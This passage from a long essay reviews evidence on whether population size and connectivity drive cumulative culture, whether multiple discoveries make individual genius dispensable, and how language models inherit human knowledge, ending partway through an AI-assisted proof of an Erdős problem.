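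The defenders seem to be right on this point. People need to copy success only some of the time, and the women in Fiji did so when they learned food taboos from prestigious neighbors.

The two sides also disagree about how to define complexity. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, defined it by how much a technology's parts depend on each other, and found that population size played a much smaller role. Henrich and colleagues reply that population size matters in this model too when learners copy the best person. They are less convincing when they treat the definition as only a question of measurement, because the theory is supposed to explain why some peoples have complex tools and others do not.

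Vaesen and colleagues gave no ground. They titled their rejoinder "The Tasmanian effect and other red herrings."

### Counting tools

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the theory in 2010 on the fishing gear of ten Pacific island societies at first contact with the West. Islands suit the question because the sea makes it clearer who could learn from whom. Kline and Boyd scored a tool's complexity by counting its working parts, as the science writer Matt Ridley explains. A stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever counted as 16. Larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. But ten societies make a small sample, and Hawaii, with 275,000 people, was far larger than the others. Read (2012) reanalyzed the island data in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* and denied that they support Henrich's model.

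Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, a group that has mostly been critical of the theory, did a larger study. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013) compared the tools that 40 farming and herding peoples used to get food. Larger populations again had more tools and more complex ones, and the relationship held after Collard and colleagues controlled for environmental risk, such as the chance of a food shortage.

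The results for hunter-gatherers have been different. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause. Only the two just described supported population size as a cause. In four of the other six, only environmental risk was related to how complex the tools were. In a fifth, risk and how often people moved camp both mattered.

The Inuit fit this pattern well. They lived in small groups and made some of the most elaborate tools of any foragers, including sinew-backed bows and harpoons with detachable heads. A hunter who may get only one chance at a seal all week has good reason to own a specialized harpoon, while a forager with plenty of other food can manage with a simple spear.

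Henrich and colleagues object that these studies counted only the members of each group, rather than everyone they could learn from. Hunter-gatherers often visit, marry and trade across group boundaries, so a band of a few hundred may learn from many thousands of people. The objection is reasonable, and it may partly explain why the theory fits the evidence from islands better. But if researchers can choose the relevant population after seeing the tools, no result will count against the theory. They would need to measure contact separately, for instance by tracing how far shells and stone traveled from their source.

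Counting the studies for and against is not a very good guide either. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) quotes a summary by Collard's group that more than two-thirds of the tests fail to support the population hypothesis. But all four of the studies that found only an effect of risk came from that same group, so counting them separately overstates how independent they are. And Vaesen and colleagues argue that the positive studies may have detected specialization, since a large society can support carpenters and blacksmiths who practice their trades full-time. If so, size still matters, but for a different reason than in Henrich's model.

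The link between risk and tools suggests that people make complicated tools where they need them, as a defender of the cognitive niche would expect. Henrich and colleagues reply that need can't create a tool that nobody has thought of. Researchers who studied ancient spear and arrow points from Texas concluded that risk had driven changes in design, but the bow had spread to Texas from elsewhere. Aboriginal Australians lived on a whole continent for about 50,000 years and never invented the bow, though some would presumably have found it useful. Most likely, contact with other groups influences which tools people can choose from, and need influences which of those they keep and refine.

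### Group size in the laboratory

Experimenters can control who learns from whom. In a 2013 study by Derex and colleagues, groups of two, four, eight or sixteen people played a computer game in which they made virtual arrowheads and fishing nets. The nets were harder to make. Larger groups' tools deteriorated less and improved more often, and these groups were more likely to keep both kinds in use.

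In 2014, Muthukrishna and colleagues compared learners who could copy one earlier person with learners who could copy five, as described in *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* (2022). Having five people to copy helped skill build up over successive generations of learners. This is close to the mechanism in Henrich's formula, since a learner with five examples can pick the best and combine it with good ideas from the others.

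A later experiment with paper airplanes had the opposite result. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) reports that planes flew farther over successive generations when each person could see one earlier plane, but not when they could see two or four. The larger groups produced a wider range of planes, including better ones, but participants made poor use of them, perhaps because they had too much to keep in mind. People who worked alone improved about as much as those who saw a single plane, so trial and error probably mattered more than examples in this task.

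A large group therefore helps only if its members can identify good examples and learn from them. Laboratory groups are also tiny and last an hour or two, so the experiments can show that a mechanism works but not how much it mattered in the Pleistocene.

### When more contact makes a group worse

*Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) kept group size fixed and varied only the connections between members. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students worked in groups of six, and each had 72 attempts to mix a remedy for an imaginary virus from three ingredients at a time.

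Two of the 56 possible mixtures of the starting ingredients gave the player a new ingredient, and each new ingredient opened up its own line of better remedies. After three discoveries along one line, further progress required combining the third discoveries from both lines. The task imitates inventions such as the wheelbarrow, which combines a wheel with a lever.

In half of the groups, after every attempt, everyone saw what all five others had made. The other groups were split into three pairs. Each person saw only their partner's remedies, but from the 36th attempt on, people occasionally visited another pair.

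The fully connected groups did better at first. When somebody found a good ingredient, the others usually adopted it within two attempts, and soon the whole group was working on the same line. They reached their best remedy after 35 attempts on average and then got stuck, because any mixture from the other line would initially have scored worse. None of them completed both lines, while seven of the 12 partly connected groups did, and all seven then combined them. In three of the five that failed, all the pairs happened to follow the same line, so they had nothing to combine when they met.

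Derex and Boyd designed the task so that progress required combining the two lines, which means it doesn't show how often real inventions require such combinations. Mixtures were also very easy to copy. Real skills are harder to learn, and a small isolated group may lose them before anyone visits. For this reason, Derex and Boyd expect an intermediate amount of contact to work best outside the laboratory. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) reached the same conclusion in *Divide and conquer*, a study of how far a population should be divided.

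Many hunter-gatherers live in partly connected groups, moving between small camps and occasionally seeing people from other camps. Researchers recorded 32 medicinal plants used by the BaYaka of Central Africa, although no single person knew them all. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* (2023) simulated Central African foragers over the past 120,000 years. Its results suggest that exchange between camps could have preserved complex culture even when few people lived in the region. In the simulation, population size and cultural complexity rose together more reliably when distant camps adopted more from each other.

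### Culture that does not follow population size

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analyzed records of 118,348 Go games played from 1600 to 2024. The variety of opening moves increased with the number of players up to a point and then fell. The recent fall came as players who had once formed many small circles merged into a few large ones. This looks much like what happened in Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups. But less variety does not necessarily mean less skill, because players may have dropped some openings after learning that they were bad.

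Beheim also reviews studies of other kinds of culture. Folk music does not clearly change faster in larger populations. The evidence on languages conflicts. Beheim cites a study that found no clear effect, while Henrich and colleagues cite one that did. These results are not very damaging to the theory, because Henrich's model requires people to recognize and copy better versions, and it is not obvious what would make one word for "dog" better than another. A missing effect in toolmaking is a much bigger problem, because people can see whose arrows hit.

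*Cultural selection shapes network structure* (2019) describes a model in which larger populations kept more skills alive, while better connected ones became more proficient at fewer skills. Proficiency jumped once people had about five connections each. Beheim cites other models in which a large but mostly unconnected population does worse than a smaller, moderately connected one.

### Which claims hold up

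Fidelity, meaning how accurately people learn from each other, has the best support. In Henrich's formula, reducing α by one β helps as much as multiplying the population by 2.7, so better teaching can make up for a large difference in numbers. *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (2015) reports an experiment in which the amount players accumulated depended strongly on whether they could see the full recipe for an item or had to work out missing parts. Among the Polar Inuit, learning failed because the teachers had died. But if copying is so uniform that everybody makes the same mistakes, β is small and nobody improves on the person they copied.

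The evidence supports a weaker claim about connection than its defenders first proposed. Some contact with other groups is clearly valuable, because it lets a people relearn skills they have lost and adopt ones they never invented. But more contact can also lead everyone to settle on the same solution, so it is not always better. Nobody has measured the best amount for a real society, and it probably depends on how hard the skills are to learn. People who could easily lose a craft need frequent contact with other experts, while people trying to invent something new may benefit from working apart for a while.

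This also makes diversity important, though most of the evidence comes from experiments and models in which the researchers decided that different solutions could be combined. The history of real machines suggests that they often can be. Early mills and clocks combined levers, pulleys, cranks and toothed gears, which inventors had first used for other purposes.

Population size by itself has the weakest support. It predicts tools fairly well among farmers and islanders but poorly among hunter-gatherers, and the most famous case of technological decline is in doubt. A very small, isolated population probably risks losing its hardest skills. Above that level, each extra person adds less even in Henrich's formula, because the gain in skill per generation depends on the logarithm of population size. Growing from 1,000 people to 10,000 adds 2.3β per generation, while the next 10,000 people add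 only 0.7β.

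## How much does progress depend on individual genius?

If a population works as a collective brain, it shouldn't matter much who makes a particular discovery, because someone else with the same background would probably have made it before long. We can check this in the written records of science and industry, which contain many cases of multiple discovery, where two or more people independently made the same discovery or invention.

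### The case from multiple discovery

In 1917 the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber used simultaneous discoveries to attack the theory that a few exceptional people drive history. Gregor Mendel had worked out the laws of inheritance in 1865, but hardly anyone noticed until 1900, when three researchers rediscovered them within weeks of each other. Kroeber wrote that the discovery came in 1900 "because it infallibly must have been discovered then" (quoted in Simonton, 2018, *Is isolation or networking the pathway to genius?*).

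Five years later, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas asked in the title of a paper whether inventions are inevitable. They listed 148 multiples, according to the Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed*. Well-known ones include oxygen, the periodic table, the prediction of Neptune and natural selection. Even mathematics has many. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) gives the example of Cook's theorem, a founding result about which problems are hard for computers. Stephen Cook proved it in Canada, and Leonid Levin found much the same result in the Soviet Union.

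The sociologist Robert Merton went further, arguing in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are paying attention to the problem. In an earlier article, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he wrote that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples." On this view, most discoveries seem to have only one discoverer because the others gave up when they heard that someone had beaten them to it.

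One of Merton's arguments, as the historian John Hedley Brooke explains, was that scientists worry a great deal about someone else making a discovery first. His rule of thumb was that if a biography said its subject cared little about priority, a dispute over priority would probably follow a few pages later. Henry Cavendish's work is better evidence. Cavendish, an extremely shy English scientist, left many findings unpublished, and others later made the same discoveries without knowing about his.

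The legal scholar Mark Lemley made a similar case for inventions in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012). He reviewed the histories of famous technologies and found that nearly all of them had several inventors working at about the same time. He concluded that patent law rests on the mistaken idea that society must reward a lone inventor for something it would otherwise never get.

### Calculus and the telephone

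Calculus is one of the best-known multiples, but whether it counts as one depends on what we count as the same discovery. Isaac Newton worked out his version in the 1660s but kept it largely to himself. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz developed his in the 1670s and published first, in 1684. They drew on many of the same earlier mathematicians, and both saw that finding the slope of a curve and finding the area under it are opposite operations. But Newton thought in terms of quantities that change over time, while Leibniz used sums and differences of tiny quantities, the version students learn today. Simonton calls the two versions radically different and says that Newton's was so cumbersome that it held back abstract mathematics in England for more than a century.

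Newton's supporters accused Leibniz of plagiarizing Newton's calculus. Leibniz had received letters from Newton and seen some of his unpublished work in 1676, but Leibniz already had his main ideas by then, and historians now generally accept that he found them himself. Europe would have had calculus by the 1680s even if Newton had died young. Mathematicians would still have had calculus without Leibniz, but they might have struggled with a worse version for a long time.

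The telephone was a much closer race. On February 14, 1876, Alexander Graham Bell beat Elisha Gray to the US Patent Office by a few hours, according to the writer Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily (2025). The legal battle cost millions of dollars and ended in Bell's favor in 1879. Telegraph companies badly wanted a way to send several messages over one wire, so both men had been trying to do it with different musical tones. Sending a voice was a fairly short step from there, which makes the close timing less surprising.

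However, Bell applied for a patent, while Gray filed a notice that he was still working on an invention. Neither had yet built a telephone that could carry intelligible speech. When Bell managed it the next month, he used a liquid transmitter much like the one in Gray's notice, and historians still argue about whether he had seen Gray's description. The two men probably had the idea independently, but the first working device may have owed something to both.

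Some supposed multiples fail this test altogether. Chester Moore Hall invented a lens free of color distortion around 1728 and kept it secret. John Dollond patented one in 1758, but only after hearing about Hall's. Simonton doesn't count this as a multiple, because Dollond already knew that such a lens was possible. That seems right, since Newton had said it was impossible, and knowing otherwise must have helped a lot.

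### Could chance produce the same pattern?

Even if every multiple on the lists was genuine, it wouldn't follow that the discoveries were inevitable, because luck alone produces multiples. If 100 chemists work separately on a problem and each has a 1 percent chance of solving it, on average one will succeed, but sometimes several will and sometimes none will.

The number of successes closely follows a Poisson distribution, the pattern that appears when many people each have a small chance of something. It also describes how many men in the Prussian army died from horse kicks each year. If the average number of discoverers per possible discovery is μ (mu), the chance of exactly *k* discoverers is

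P(k) = μᵏe^(−μ) / k!

With an average of one discoverer per possible discovery, 37 percent of possible discoveries have no discoverer, 37 percent have one, and 26 percent have two or more. So about 42 percent of the discoveries that somebody makes are multiples. The table shows the results for other averages.

| Average discoverers per possible discovery | Discoveries nobody makes | Multiples among discoveries made |
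|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 84% |

A historian in the third row's world could easily list many multiples and conclude that progress was inevitable, even though more than a third of the possible discoveries never happened.

The real lists look much like this. Discoveries with one discoverer are the most common, and those with two outnumber all those with three or more. Simonton argues that if discoveries were inevitable, those with many discoverers should be more common than those with few. *Abstracts 1-199*, Simonton's summary of his papers, reports that a Poisson distribution accounts for nearly all the variation in the lists by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. He later analyzed 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, and found the most support for chance as the explanation, followed by the spirit of the times.

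This is a good argument against using multiples as proof of inevitability. But nobody can count missed discoveries, so the estimate of their share comes entirely from the model. The model also ignores that people usually stop working on a problem once they hear that someone has solved it. Suppose that people would find a certain result about once every five years, and that news takes three months to spread. After the first discovery, the chance that someone else will make it before hearing the news is only about 5 percent. Yet the chance that nobody would find the result in 20 years is less than 2 percent. Multiples can therefore be rare even when discovery is nearly certain.

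Simonton's own data suggest that how fast news of discoveries spreads matters a lot. The average gap between duplicate discoveries fell from about 86 years in the sixteenth century to about two in the twentieth, and he attributes the drop to faster communication.

He also claims that physics would look very different if Copernicus, Galileo or Einstein had died in infancy. The chance model doesn't support this. If one of the 100 chemists dies, the chance that nobody solves the problem rises by less than half a percentage point.

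The answer changes if people differ greatly in ability. Suppose one brilliant chemist has a 40 percent chance of solving the problem and 50 others have a 1 percent chance each. The chance that nobody solves it is still about 36 percent, and about a third of such problems that get solved would have more than one solver. But without the brilliant chemist, the chance of failure would rise to about 60 percent. A list of multiple discoveries from this world would look fairly similar to one from a world where all chemists had equal ability, even though one person made a very large difference.

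Merton described a great scientist as the equivalent of many lesser ones, who would eventually have made the same discoveries between them. He also accepted that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, because historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many people tried and failed. He therefore warned funders against treating duplicate research as waste, since a hard problem might go unsolved for a long time if they paid only one team to work on it.

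### How often do researchers duplicate each other today?

Famous cases can't show how common multiples are, because people compile the lists by looking for them. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy reviews broader counts. The best data come from structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large biological molecules. Journals require researchers to deposit each new structure in a shared database before publication, and the database keeps it secret, usually for two to six months. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) found 1,611 races in which a second team deposited the same or a very similar structure before the first team's became public.

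| Field and period | What researchers counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sciences, 1966 | Scientists whom others had already beaten to the result of their current project | 1.2% | Clancy |
| Structural biology, 1999–2017 | Projects in a race at the time of publication | 5% | Hill and Stein |
| Evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | Lasting new terms that more than one paper introduced in the same year | 5.6% | Clancy |
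| US patents, 1998–2014 | Patents in a dispute over who invented first | at most 0.02% | Clancy |

These figures measure different things. Clancy estimates that the scientists in the 1966 survey had about a 2.5 percent chance of being beaten to the result on any one project, assuming they were on average halfway through their projects. The figure for evolutionary medicine is probably too high, because some of the papers had the same author. The patent figure covers only formal disputes and misses inventors who gave up when they found an earlier patent. Using another measure, Clancy estimates that inventors reinvent at most about 8 percent of patented inventions over a decade.

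Another method identifies pairs of papers that later papers repeatedly cite together. Clancy reports that it found 10,927 pairs among 29.3 million papers, but it can detect only papers with enough citations. Its inventor writes in INSEAD Knowledge that some of these pairs are more alike than others.

Clancy uses the figures for papers to estimate what would happen if a scientist dropped a project. If someone else has a 2 to 3 percent chance of publishing the idea each year, there is a 54 to 67 percent chance that nobody will do so within 20 years. This would mean that most research depends on the particular scientists doing it.

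But the estimate depends heavily on the period over which the risk applies. Hill and Stein found a 3 percent chance of losing a race in the months between deposit and release. If the risk is 3 percent every four months, the chance that nobody else solves the structure within 20 years is only about 16 percent. This calculation is still too simple, because it treats all proteins as equally popular.

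Some projects are far more popular than others, and this variation matters more than the average. Clancy cites an earlier version of the same research, in which papers on structures that two teams had solved received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* explains that the most promising projects attract the most competitors. An important idea with a 10 percent chance of rediscovery each year would have only a 12 percent chance of going unfound for 20 years.

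Clancy concludes that if one person doesn't make a main discovery, someone else likely will, but that this is not true of the details. This would also explain why Lemley and others found that so many famous inventions were made independently by more than one person. The discoveries most likely to be missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterward, since few people look for them.

Wars and political divisions provide another test, because they keep people from hearing about each other's results. Clancy reports that during the First World War, scientists cited far fewer papers from the other side, and the two sides' research topics grew less similar. Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation for much longer. When the Cold War ended, a Soviet colleague helped the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Nobody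 he had asked in America could help, but Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

The Soviet Union was strong in some of these fields because Andrei Kolmogorov built a school around himself in Moscow that attracted talented students such as Vladimir Arnold. So an individual can have a large influence on what a whole country studies. However, Cook and Levin independently proved the same major theorem on opposite sides of the Iron Curtain.

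### Evidence that individuals matter

Scientists and artists differ widely in how much important work they produce. Simonton illustrates this with Lotka's law, under which the number of people who produce a given number of important works falls roughly with the square of that number. For every 100 people who produce one important work, about 25 produce two, 11 produce three and only one produces ten. In his example of 155 people, the 30 who produce three or more account for about half of all the important works. The pattern is similar in opera. Of the 72 composers behind the 150 works in one standard guide, 49 wrote only one each, while Verdi and Wagner together wrote 25.

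Ability is only part of the explanation. People with early successes get better jobs and more attention, and people who produce more have more chances to succeed. Hill and Stein measured the effect of reputation by comparing teams of very different standing that solved the same structures. A well-known lab that beat an unknown one received 65 percent of their combined citations, while an unknown lab that beat a well-known one received only 46 percent. Citations therefore exaggerate the differences between scientists, though probably not enough to account for all of Lotka's law.

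The early deaths of eminent scientists provide evidence that doesn't depend on counting successes. *Superstar Extinction* (2010), by the economist Pierre Azoulay and colleagues, found that when eminent life scientists died early, their collaborators' output fell and did not recover. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), also by Azoulay and colleagues, found that after such deaths, people who had not worked with the star began to publish more in the star's field, and unusually many of these papers became highly cited. The stars had evidently given their collaborators something hard to replace, but they had also, deliberately or not, kept others out. These studies therefore don't show that a field as a whole slows down when it loses its leader.

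In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Agarwal and Gaule measured talent before it had produced any research, using teenagers' scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Those with higher scores went on to publish more mathematics and receive more citations, even though everyone in the competition was exceptionally good. But competitors from poorer countries published less than those from rich countries with the same scores. Mathematical ability therefore matters even near the top of the human range, but mathematicians also need universities, teachers and colleagues to be productive. The gap between countries also suggests that the world has missed some discoveries because the people who could have made them never had the chance.

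A few discoveries seem to have had no close rival. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, is probably the best example. The mathematician David Hilbert arrived at equations for it at almost the same time, in late 1915, but he had taken up the problem after hearing Einstein lecture on the unfinished theory. Mendel was about 35 years ahead of anyone else, but his lead made little difference because biologists didn't take up his work until others had repeated it. An individual can be far ahead of other researchers, but they usually have to catch up before the discovery has much effect.

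### Is genius a matter of being in the right place?

Henrich and Muthukrishna reject what they call the "myth of the heroic brain," the idea that innovation comes mainly from the processing power of individual minds. They criticize Pinker, who wrote in 1997 that someone "knuckles down, racks his brain, musters his ingenuity" and invents something. They argue that most inventions recombine ideas already in circulation, and that several people often make the same invention independently because the same ideas reach them. On this view, someone who looks like a genius was often well placed to encounter the right ideas.

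A study of American patents from 1880 to 1940 compared people with the same surname in different counties and found that those in more diverse counties patented more. This suggests that surroundings affect how inventive people are, though it doesn't show that differences between individuals are unimportant.

Even Newton was better connected than his reputation as a loner suggests. Simonton counts five notable rivals, seven friends among the great scientists of his day and 26 professional contacts. One of those friends, Edmond Halley, helped bring about the *Principia*, Newton's most important book. Among 2,026 eminent scientists, the more eminent had more such ties. But famous people attract contacts, so some of these ties probably resulted from success.

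Henrich applied the argument to Einstein in his 2025 interview with Patel. While working as a patent clerk, Einstein belonged to a small reading group called the Olympia Academy. Henrich says the group read about all the major ideas that went into special relativity, including the idea that time is relative. Einstein also examined patents for synchronizing distant clocks, which made him think about how long signals take to arrive. Around the same time, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré found the same equations but interpreted them less radically.

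This explains very well why special relativity appeared when it did, but less well why Einstein was the one who found it. Even if discoveries are combinations, somebody has to recognize which combination is right. The other members of the reading group had access to the same books and didn't come up with the theory. Poincaré was one of the leading mathematicians in Europe and much better connected than Einstein, who was a clerk in Bern, but he stopped short of Einstein's interpretation.

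Patel raised a similar objection, asking why the same person also published groundbreaking papers on other subjects in 1905. Henrich replied that Einstein was "obviously" a special individual and that people do differ genetically in how likely they are to make discoveries. These concessions bring his position fairly close to Merton's. He added that Einstein's intuitions then misled him for decades, when he refused to accept that quantum mechanics was fundamentally random.

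### Would a mind beyond the human range fit the pattern?

Whether a discovery would have been made without the person who made it depends mostly on how many people could see that it was worth looking for. Someone else would very probably have come up with calculus, the telephone and special relativity, but an obscure result, or one whose importance nobody recognized beforehand, might well not have been found.

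The length of the delay is harder to estimate. Simonton reports that in about a fifth of multiples, the discoveries came within a year of each other, while in more than a third they were a decade or more apart. These figures leave out discoveries that nobody repeated, so they probably understate how long the world would have waited for a typical discovery. A delay that matters little over centuries can matter a great deal to rivals. A company that made every important discovery in its field ten years before anyone else would dominate that field, even if each discovery was inevitable.

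The history of science provides much less evidence about an ability beyond the human range. Patel suggested that Henrich's work makes it less likely that a single superintelligence would be extremely powerful. Henrich agreed, because he thinks people wrongly credit individual brainpower with what networks of minds achieved over long periods. Patel then pointed out that ants have evolved farming, livestock and a division of labor, but that no amount of natural selection would let ants land on the moon. The abilities of a network's members may limit what it can do, however large it is.

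Patel's objection is strong. Multiples show that one talented person can often replace another, as we would expect if the leading people in a field have similar abilities. They can't show what a much more able mind would find, because any discovery too hard for humans is missing from the record. Merton's idea of genius suggests that such a mind might do the work of a whole field, if the advantage of greater ability continues beyond the human range. The Olympiad results show no obvious limit near the top, but they cover only a small part of the relevant scale.

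Such a mind would still need evidence. Mendel had to grow his peas, and structural biologists often had to spend months or years crystallizing a single protein and examining it with x-rays. The AI system AlphaFold later learned to predict the structures of many proteins without new crystals, but it trained on structures that thousands of human researchers had already determined and shared.

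## What do language models inherit from human culture?

AlphaFold learned from a single scientific database, but language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from much of what people have written and put online. Franklin's crews had no manual on hunting seals through the ice, while a language model has probably trained on several descriptions of it. If people succeed mainly through inherited knowledge, as the cultural school believes, a model might acquire much of what made humans dominant without repeating the history that produced it. How much it acquires depends on what writing contains and what training can extract from it.

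### How predicting words passes on knowledge

Most of the training is one exercise, which a program repeats trillions of times. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The program calculates the model's error as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. The error is about 0.7 if *p* is 50 percent and 4.6 if *p* is 1 percent. The program then slightly adjusts the billions of numbers that make up the model to reduce that error.

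Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) point out in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* that a model can learn from simple frequencies alone that "morning" often follows "Good". But it helps to know something about yeast to complete "The dough didn't rise because the hot water had killed the...", and to be able to add times to complete "The train leaves at 2:40 and takes 95 minutes, so it arrives at...". No model can store every possible timetable, so it reduces its error most by learning a method that works for all of them.

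The exercise therefore rewards a model for absorbing facts, methods and ways of reasoning that millions of people recorded for their own purposes. It also rewards learning which tastes and opinions tend to go together in a society. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) attributes part of language models' success to these associations.

### How this differs from a child's learning

Learning from text is social learning on a scale no child could match. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 2.6 billion words in 60 years, while large models train on many trillions. A forager's child learns mainly from a few dozen people. A model learns from physicians, mechanics and mathematicians who never met, many of them long dead. Training takes months, but anyone who has the finished model can copy it exactly, whereas every child has to learn from the beginning.

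Children learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the words a language model needs, partly because they can see what people are talking about, ask questions and try things out. A child who tips a cup too far learns from the spill. During its initial training, a model never acts on anything, and its only feedback is whether it predicted the text correctly.

A language model also doesn't choose whom to copy. Women in Fiji learned food taboos from prestigious neighbors, but a model learns to predict the writing of cranks and experts alike. Developers try to correct this by selecting better texts and then training the model on answers that people have rated. This later training works a little like copying successful people, with the raters deciding what counts as success.

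Language models reproduce human culture with uneven accuracy. A model can recite a famous poem perfectly but invent a detail about an obscure one. *AI as Social Technology*, an essay by political scientist Henry Farrell and statistician Cosma Shalizi for the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains that training for good average performance means accepting worse performance in rare situations, and that a model may give no sign that it is in one. This could be a serious weakness, because the knowledge people need to live in a particular place is often local and odd, such as the !Kung San's knowledge of which beetle's larvae to use for arrow poison.

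Training on human ratings can also remove variety. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports giving an American and a Chinese model eight tasks on which psychologists had found differences between Americans and East Asians. The models' answers did not consistently match the cultural pattern of either the developer's country or the language of the question. On some tasks about emotion, the answers were uniformly cheerful, which Hu and colleagues attribute to training on human ratings. The models date from 2025 or earlier and the tasks were narrow, but the result suggests that a model can learn from many cultures and still express much less variety than those cultures contain.

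### Is a model a mind or a library?

The best-known attempt to apply the cultural view to AI is *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025). It argues that large models, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, let people use information that others have gathered, and that it is a mistake to think of these models as intelligent agents. Shalizi (2025), a co-author, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how culture passes from mind to mind.

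Farrell and colleagues compare language models to markets. A price summarizes what a great many buyers and sellers know about a product, so a baker can respond to a poor harvest without knowing that it happened. The price is useful even though it leaves out nearly all the detail, and nobody thinks the market is a person. A model, they argue, similarly summarizes an enormous body of writing. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants, as well as on the people who rated the model's answers.

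On this account, models lack the abilities that make culture possible. People perceive a changing world, form new ideas about it, revise them when the evidence changes and set themselves new goals. A population that only copied would have nothing worth copying, much as in Rogers' model. Farrell and colleagues saw no reason in principle why a machine couldn't do these things, but wrote that existing systems were very far from doing so and that making large models bigger would not change this. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, makes the related philosophical argument that models reliably pass on information that people have already justified but can't justify it themselves.

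Farrell and colleagues are clearly right that language models get their knowledge from human culture. But a newly trained engineer's knowledge also comes almost entirely from other people, and we don't conclude that the engineer is a kind of library. The important question is whether the learner can use what it has inherited to solve a problem that nobody has solved.

Lupyan and colleagues regard vocabulary as a store of discoveries that are much easier to learn than to make. Few people could invent a system of number words, but nearly everyone can learn one, and adults who never learned number words have trouble with exact quantities even when they live among people who count. On this view, language is a compressed description of the world as humans see it, and a learner that predicts it well enough will recover much of the structure that produced it, including causes and effects. Lupyan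 and colleagues cite evidence that language models have learned causal links, and relations between things people perceive, that many researchers thought were impossible to learn from text.

Lupyan and colleagues agree with Farrell and colleagues that human intelligence owes less to individual brainpower than to language and culture, and that language models depend on the mental work of countless people. But they expect training to produce a working model of the world, while Farrell and colleagues describe it as producing a summary of texts. If a language model were only a summary, it should do badly on problems whose answers nobody has written down.

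### The claim that models only imitate

Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik tested an early version of this claim with tools. In one problem, people and language models had to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. The options included a ruler, which is often used with a compass but doesn't help here, and a teapot, which is unrelated to drawing but has a round base that can be traced. Children and adults usually picked the useful object. The language models, which dated from 2023 or earlier, could identify which objects usually go together but were worse than the children at finding a new use for one. Yiu and colleagues concluded that models could imitate but not yet innovate.

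Recent results in mathematics have made that reading outdated, though it was reasonable for those models. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved within six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. According to the same analysis, as quoted in Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026), 95 of the top 300 problems were resolved in 2026, 88 of them by AI systems or people working with AI and seven by people alone.

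Many of the results came on October 6, when OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63 percent of them and special cases of another 27 percent. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, which seems to rule out the teams of thousands of AI agents that OpenAI had used for earlier results. But the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it failed on roughly nine out of ten.

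These successes might still be a sophisticated form of imitation. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (Schneier on Security, August 2026) divided AI's results into counterexamples, which refute a statement with a single case, and new applications of known techniques. Counterexamples now account for only a small part of the record. They made up 21 percent of OpenAI's October results. In djbinder's top 300, they made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

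The second category fits much better. The mathematician Roman Sauer, responding in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognized a favorite trick in OpenAI's solutions to two nearly unrelated problems. The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. Sauer and a colleague had used it in a paper, and another mathematician had extended it. Sauer called the new solutions deeply creative.

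The cultural school can't easily dismiss this as imitation, because Henrich and Muthukrishna see most human inventions as recombinations too. Jens Reimer applied a known technique to an existing problem when he put a ship's rudder on a kayak. If that counts as innovation, so does using a geometric trick in a field where nobody had thought to try it.

### What was new in one proof

A problem from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős shows how a proof can combine inherited and new parts. Erdős left hundreds of open questions, and as late as August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported that AI's greatest successes in mathematics had come from working on them.

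The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers above 1 in which no number divides another. The primes form one such set, and so do the numbers from 51 to 100. One measure of a primitive set's size is the sum of 1/(*n* ln *n*) over every number *n* in it. Erdős proved in 1935 that this sum never exceeds a certain limit. Jared Lichtman, who spent four years on the question, later proved that the primes have the largest sum, about 1.64. Erdős had also asked whether the sums for sets containing only very large numbers could stay noticeably above 1.

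In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro proved that they can't. The central idea is easiest to follow as a random walk down through the whole numbers:

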